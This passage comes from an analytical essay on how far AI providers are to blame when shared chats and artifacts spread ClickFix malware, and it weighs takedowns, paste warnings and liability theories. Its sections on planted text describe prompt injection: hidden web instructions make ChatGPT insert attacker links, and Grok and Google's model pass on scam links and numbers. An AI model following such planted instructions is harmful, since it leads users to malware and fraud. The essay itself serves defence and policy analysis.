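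A limit on early visitors would fit the attacks better. Until it has checked a new page, the provider could open the link to only the first 100 people who aren't signed in. The Homebrew guide and the copy of Anthropic's download page each had thousands of views, and a limit of 100 would have prevented nearly all of those. Attackers would have to publish many more pages, which would take work and give the provider more chances to notice. An honest user whose chat suddenly became popular would have to wait for the check.

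### Why removing one link at a time prevents little

Anyone can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Anthropic's help page on public links explains how a chat's owner can turn off the link, but not how a reader can report it.

Trend Micro's figures give some indication of how much removing shared chats can achieve. In the fifth wave of the campaign it followed, it recorded 289 visits across at least 45 shared Claude chats, and in the sixth, 337 visits across at least 61. Both waves averaged about six visits per chat. The busiest chat in the fifth wave had 55 visits, so most of the others had fewer than the average.

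Unless the provider also stops the account or the ad, deleting a chat mostly determines which copy of the instructions people see. Suppose Anthropic had deleted every chat right after its third recorded visit, which would have been extremely fast. This would have prevented about three later visits to each chat on average, or about half of all visits. But the attackers only had to point the ad at another chat, and those people would have seen the same instructions there. The attackers were using about five different chats a day in the fifth wave and more than two a day in the sixth.

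Removing ads one by one has the same weakness. Trend Micro found 33 new Google campaign IDs in the sixth wave, or about ten visits per ID. Stopping all the ads at once seems to work better. When the ads seemed to stop in mid-May, Moonlock could still open the malicious chats, but apparently few people were finding them.

These numbers come from Trend Micro's customers, and the real number of visits per chat could be much higher. If Trend Micro saw one visit in a hundred, each chat had about 600 visitors, and deleting it quickly would have kept more people from seeing it. But the attackers could have replaced it just as easily.

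A provider can find more malicious chats from each report by searching for everything connected to the reported page. Banning the account removes the other chats published from it, though nobody has reported how many accounts the attackers used. A search for near-identical text could find copies on other accounts. Trend Micro describes at least two visual variants of the guide, which suggests that many of the chats were close copies. Attackers could use the assistant to vary the wording, but every version would still need to include a command. Such a search poses little risk to honest users if an employee reviews the matches before deleting them.

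Removal could also help people who have already pasted the command. Instead of leaving a dead link, the provider could post a notice that the page had distributed malware, with advice to change passwords and move any cryptocurrency. Deleting a shared ChatGPT link doesn't delete the copies that readers have saved to their own accounts, so OpenAI could warn those readers directly.

### Warnings when someone copies or pastes

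Apple's paste warning doesn't depend on what the command contains or whether it came from an AI platform or a Medium article. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, the warning appears if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common programming tools, and the text comes from a browser, a messaging app or something similar.

The warning is more useful to people like the Mac owner with a full disk than to the victims of many of the 2026 attacks, because people who search for Claude Code or Homebrew often have the programming tools that switch it off. About 83% of the traffic in Trend Micro's study came from pages aimed at people looking for AI development tools. The warning also stays off for 24 hours after someone sets up a new Mac, when a programmer might well install Homebrew.

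Apple has a good reason for these exemptions. Programmers paste commands often, and if they saw a warning each time, they would soon click "Paste Anyway" out of habit. A separate warning for commands that hide their download address would interrupt them much less.

macOS 26.4 also has a protection that covers programmers. When someone pastes a command into any terminal program, macOS follows what the command does, checks the addresses it contacts against a list of malicious ones and blocks known threats. This costs users almost nothing, but attackers who keep changing their download addresses can stay ahead of the list for a while.

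Attackers have found a way around the paste warning. AppleInsider's *Mac Script Editor becomes new entry point for ClickFix malware* describes a fake cleanup guide that opens Script Editor, another program built into macOS, so the victim never pastes anything into Terminal. Apple also scans scripts, but blocks only those that match malware it knows.

Windows has less protection of this kind. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) points out that Windows Terminal's paste warning relies on users suspecting that they might be under attack. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) advises organisations to disable the Run box for staff who don't need it. That is practical in an office with an IT department, but few people would do it at home.

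A browser can intervene earlier, when the user copies the command. Opera (2026) launched Paste Protect on 2 July and describes it as the first built-in defence against ClickFix in a major browser. It is on by default and stops suspicious commands from reaching the clipboard, so it should help whether the victim was going to paste into Terminal, the Run box or another program. Opera has not published figures on how many attacks Paste Protect misses.

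ITPro's *Opera browser thinks it has the solution to stopping ClickFix malware attacks* notes that the feature has to scan everything the user copies. Some people will dislike this. Users can turn off the warnings for websites they approve, and a programmer who copies commands from ChatGPT every day has good reason to approve chatgpt.com. If the approval covers the whole domain, it also turns off the warnings on every shared chat there, including an attacker's.

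## How responsibility differs from case to case

Ruth could have good reason to blame the AI company even if she lost every lawsuit. Courts may reject her claims because she lost only money, but that doesn't affect whether the company should have protected her. The attacker is always the most to blame. Five questions help judge how much blame the company shares: who determined the words, whose voice they appeared in, what the company knew, what it could have prevented and how much effort or money that would have taken, and whether it profited.

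### Eight cases compared

| Case | Who determined the words | Whose voice | What the provider knew | What it could have done, and the cost | Did it profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-space and Atlas chats, December 2025 | The attacker chose the command; the model may have written the rest | ChatGPT's or Grok's | Criminals abused other sharing services, but this method was new | A plain warning against running commands would have cost little | Not directly; Google sold ads for the ChatGPT links |
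| Homebrew guide, February 2026 | The attacker, though Claude at least reproduced the guide | A guide's on claude.ai, with a small notice | The December reports were public | Anthropic could have searched its own site for similar pages | Not directly; Google sold the ads |
| Fake outage notice, May 2026 | The attacker | OpenAI's own | Tas had warned OpenAI about fake pages in January | A pop-up like Gemini's would have cost visitors one click | Not directly; Google showed the ads |
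| "Apple Support" chats, May to July 2026 | The attacker, if Claude only repeated a prepared guide | Claude's, with Apple's apparent approval | Albayrak had described the method publicly in May | Leaving out display names would have cost almost nothing | Not directly; Google sold the ads |
| Copied download page, July 2026 | The attacker planned it; Claude probably built it | Anthropic's own, apart from a small notice | Attackers had used artifacts since February | Anthropic could have looked for copies of its own page | Not directly; Microsoft sold the ad |
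| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 | The attacker, through hidden instructions | ChatGPT's, under an official-sounding name | Attackers had used a similar excuse in May | OpenAI could have looked for bots that give everyone the same reply | Not directly; Google sold the ads |
| Grok's replies on X, September 2025 | Scammers supplied the link; Grok repeated it | Grok's own | X already barred such links from ads | X could have applied its own rule to Grok's replies | Yes, the same company sold the ads |
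| False cruise-line number, summer 2025 | Scammers planted the number; Google's model chose it | Google's own | Scam numbers had long appeared in search results | Using only vetted numbers would have left out some small businesses | Only indirectly, through people's use of its search engine |

Most of the difference in responsibility comes from whose voice the instructions appeared in, what the provider knew, and how hard the harm was to prevent. Who chose the words doesn't separate the cases much, because an attacker determined the dangerous part in every one. Profit doesn't separate them much either. OpenAI and Anthropic may have earned a few subscription fees from the attackers, and sharing advertises their products, but honest sharing does that too.

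The case against the provider is clearest for Grok's replies on X, because the same company sold the ad, had a rule against the link and ran the assistant that posted it. The case is weakest against OpenAI and xAI in December 2025, when the method was new. The "Apple Support" chats used much the same trick, but Anthropic is more to blame for the July chat because the company had already had two months to stop printing names it hadn't checked.

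### The provider as a host

*The Ethics of Social Media* (Howard, 2024), a philosophical paper on why platforms should moderate content, rejects the argument that platforms only supply a space, which abusive users freely choose to misuse. Applied to AI, this argument is the view most favourable to providers. On this view, OpenAI doesn't want anyone robbed, and the thief freely chooses to misuse the same Share button it offers everyone else.

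Howard compares a platform to a parking garage whose owner refuses to install proper lighting. The owner doesn't commit the robberies that foreseeably follow, but is complicit in them. By contrast, a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub isn't complicit if the passenger kills someone there in a fight, because the driver couldn't have expected it. The garage owner also doesn't have to prevent every crime, since that would mean closing a garage that is useful to the public.

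Howard was writing about social media, but suggests that the argument extends to other platforms, such as search engines, and it fits shared chats well. It also separates two duties. Anyone who learns of a danger and can reasonably remove it should do so, as Anthropic did when it disabled the chats that Trend Micro had reported. A company that provides the space must also look for dangers itself. The July chat, with "Apple Support" still in Anthropic's notice, suggests that the company hadn't done enough to look for them.

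When an attacker plants text for ChatGPT to read, OpenAI can't claim to be only a host, because ChatGPT writes the resulting answer itself. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* describes web pages with hidden instructions that can make ChatGPT put an attacker's clickable link in its answer.

OpenAI's better defence is that it can't fully prevent these attacks. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports the company's view that some such attacks on AI browsers will probably persist. If so, it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for every successful attack. But knowing that its model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions gives OpenAI more reason to limit the damage. According to eWeek, the software that displays ChatGPT's answers may trust links from outside pages. OpenAI could show such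 links as plain text, with their source, even if it never solves the underlying problem.

### The provider as a voucher

The opposing view is that a company vouches for whatever it displays as its own. It has worked to make people trust its name and benefits when they do, so it should answer for what appears under it. Huntress objected to Anthropic's notice on these grounds, writing that the platform repeated the attacker's chosen name "as if it were an established fact". This view also explains why a copy of Anthropic's download page on claude.ai seems worse than an ordinary shared chat with the same malware.

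Disclaimers are a problem for the idea that a company vouches for the content it hosts. Someone who passes on a letter marked "I haven't checked this" hasn't vouched for it. The Atlas chat had a notice identifying it as a copy of a conversation, and Anthropic's artifacts are labeled "unverified". But if any disclaimer were enough to remove responsibility, a company could let strangers copy its own download page and owe their victims nothing.

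A disclaimer should reduce responsibility only as far as it corrects what the page leads people to believe. The Atlas notice reduces OpenAI's responsibility somewhat, because an attentive reader could work out from it that OpenAI hadn't written the guide. The notice on the copied download page corrected very little, and the "Apple Support" notice strengthened the false impression.

In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, a law review article on the economics of platform liability, Spier and Van Loo (2025) note that people often ignore disclosures or react in the opposite way from what was intended. They conclude that disclosures can't replace liability unless there is evidence that they work. The same standard seems fair for moral blame. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that its notices stop people from following a malicious guide.

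The vouching view is also incomplete. OpenAI could be at fault for leaving a known danger on its website even where its name added little credibility, as may have been the case with the disk-space guide.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This "least-cost avoider" may be a company that did nothing wrong. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the law sometimes holds intermediaries accountable on this basis even when someone else caused the harm. The principle puts the burden where it will do the most good, without requiring anyone to decide whether the reader was hearing the assistant or the attacker.

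Holding the platform liable is especially attractive when the wrongdoer can't pay. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) used an economic model and found that platforms needn't be liable if the harmful firms using them can pay for all the damage. If those firms can't, making the platform pay the rest gives it a reason to look for and block them. The thieves in these cases are even harder to collect from, because victims don't know who they are.

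Spier and Van Loo add that courts should ask what a platform could do, rather than what it has done. Otherwise a company could protect itself by never checking anything. Claude recognised the scam in Moonlock's test, for example, but it would be perverse to blame Anthropic more than a rival whose model hadn't noticed it. The test is better used as evidence of what any large provider could build.

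Calabresi's principle fits Apple's case poorly. An earlier paste warning in macOS might have stopped many of these attacks, so Apple may have been the cheapest avoider. But Apple hadn't hosted the pages or sold the ads, and the attackers were misusing its name too, so it would be odd to blame it more than the companies that brought the guide to the victim. The principle is more useful for deciding who should act next than for deciding who has wronged Ruth. It can also excuse other companies too easily, since several of them could have prevented the same infection at little cost.

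### The company that sold the advertisement

There is a strong case that Google deserves more of the blame than the AI provider for the December 2025 case, because few strangers would have seen the chat without advertising. Huntress says the attacker in the July case paid Google to place the lure above Anthropic's own website. In effect, the same thing happened to people looking for OpenAI's browser.

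Howard argues that a platform has a stricter duty when it amplifies harmful content than when it merely hosts it, just as an arms dealer does more wrong by selling a terrorist a bigger weapon. Howard measures amplification against a baseline in which people find a post only by following its author or searching for it, and an ad goes well beyond that. Spier and Van Loo reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs, arguing that the more a platform decides who sees what, the more cheaply it should be able to build in safety checks.

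Hijacked accounts make responsibility harder to assign. According to Anvilogic, the attackers behind the February campaign had broken into legitimate Google Ads accounts. Google would have seen an established customer advertising a page on a reputable domain. Huntress writes that this kind of ad contains nothing for the ad network to reject.

Google could see that the ad led to a page anyone can publish. It also holds the advertiser's settings, so it can investigate an ad that outsiders such as Maharaj have trouble reproducing. A hijacked account is a fair excuse for the first such ad, but a poor one after months of similar ads.

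This argument doesn't apply to every case. The false cruise-line number got into Google's answer without anyone having to buy an ad. Google is responsible in that case because its model selected the number and presented it as correct.

### What users can be expected to judge

On one view, the person who runs a command should judge whether it is safe. ICLE's *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* argues that social media users can usually avoid harm most easily, though platforms are sometimes better placed. The argument has some force here, because no filter catches everything and only the user is present just before the command runs. Kaspersky advises people to avoid following guides they didn't ask for and don't fully understand, or to ask a chatbot what a command does, which takes about a minute.

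If a million people each spent one minute a month checking a command, they would spend a total of about 16,700 hours a month, much of it repeating checks that a provider could make once. They would also have to suspect something first. Huntress wrote that the victims in its December case "aren't being careless", and that seems right for people who rarely use Terminal. Programmers looking for Homebrew had a better chance of noticing the attack, because the attackers had replaced a readable command with a scrambled one. Those programmers bear a little more responsibility for pasting it, but still far less than the attackers.

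The view fails when people follow the advice. Someone who asks their own assistant about a command may get a bad answer because the assistant has read an attacker's page. Rivlin looked for the phone number in the cruise line's app before searching Google. Visitors to the fake outage notice saw only a download button and no command.

Spier and Van Loo propose presuming that users can't protect themselves unless the platform proves otherwise. They argue that users lack the information to judge a platform's safety, which is true of someone who can't read the command. The part of their argument about social media addiction doesn't apply to someone with a full disk.

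### What providers could have foreseen

Before December 2025, OpenAI had no public example of a shared chat spreading malware through search ads. But it had plenty of warning about the techniques involved, since ClickFix and the abuse of other sharing services were both well known.

OpenAI had also reconsidered its sharing feature only four months earlier, when it removed the "discoverable" option after growing complaints about privacy (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). The statement Willison quotes explains that the option was meant "to help people discover useful conversations", but doesn't mention that a stranger might publish a conversation designed to harm its readers. OpenAI may have discussed this risk privately. If it didn't, it missed a good opportunity, because it was already thinking about what strangers could find.

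OpenAI should have foreseen that criminals would try to misuse shared chats, and a plain warning on each page would have been a reasonable precaution. But it would be harsh to blame the company for failing to predict this particular combination of a chat, an ad and a pasted command.

After the reports of December 2025, that excuse no longer held for OpenAI, xAI or other companies with similar features. Anthropic offered much the same feature, and a company that learns of an attack on a competitor's product should check whether its own is vulnerable. Attackers were using Claude artifacts by February 2026 and shared Claude chats by May. In August, Cato Networks was still finding new variants, including a fake download of OpenAI's Codex, according to Huntress.

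Providers had much longer to prepare for planted text. *Not what you've signed up for*, a research paper from February 2023, described how an attacker could make an assistant put malicious links in its answers, and how the assistant might claim the authority of an official service. The false security warning in Gemini's summaries, which Figueroa described more than two years later, followed that pattern closely. The paper was about hidden instructions, so it was less help in anticipating false phone numbers, but Google already knew about those from its ordinary search results.

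### Would heavier duties end useful sharing?

A company that fears blame for every malicious page may remove harmless pages or stop offering public links, a danger ICLE calls collateral censorship. In *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* (2024), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra argues that government interference in companies' decisions about content violates the companies' rights and discourages innovation.

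Inserra objects to government interference, so his objection doesn't count against the moral duty. As Howard points out, someone can oppose a law and still think a platform should remove dangerous content. Customers and advertisers can pressure a company without any law.

The worry about overcautious companies applies to moral pressure too. Spier and Van Loo give an example of how too much liability can lead a platform to remove a page that does more good than harm. Suppose a page is worth 15 to its users, earns the platform 10 and does 40 of harm to other people. It does more harm than good, and a platform that must pay 40 will remove it. If the platform earns 30 instead, the page does more good than harm (45 against 40), but the platform will still remove it. Spier and Van Loo would therefore subtract the users' benefit from the harm and charge the platform only 25. The platform would then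 keep the page if it earned 30 and remove it if it earned 10.

A malicious guide benefits nobody except the thief, so no benefit to users offsets its harm. The danger in removing such guides is that a company will also remove honest chats by mistake. Spier and Van Loo suggest holding a platform liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and giving users notice and a right to appeal when it removes something. Moral blame can work the same way. Anthropic deserves blame only for the malicious chats it could have stopped with reasonable care.

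The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed. Spier and Van Loo cite a study in which manufacturers facing low or moderate liability spent more on research as their risk rose, while those facing high liability spent less. In another study, limits on damages were associated with fewer new patents for medical devices. But Spier and Van Loo also mention makers of child car seats who left the market in the 1980s during a wave of lawsuits. None of this evidence concerns shared chats, so it can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic would react to liability.

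Heavier duties could also favour large firms. Spier and Van Loo note that Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, mostly by automated means, and a start-up with ten employees can't build such a system. They would take a platform's technical and financial capacity into account, which answers much of the objection. Size doesn't guarantee effort, since Weebly removed a far larger share of reported phishing pages than Google Sites did. A small company would struggle to scan every chat, but it could leave unchecked names off public pages at almost no cost.
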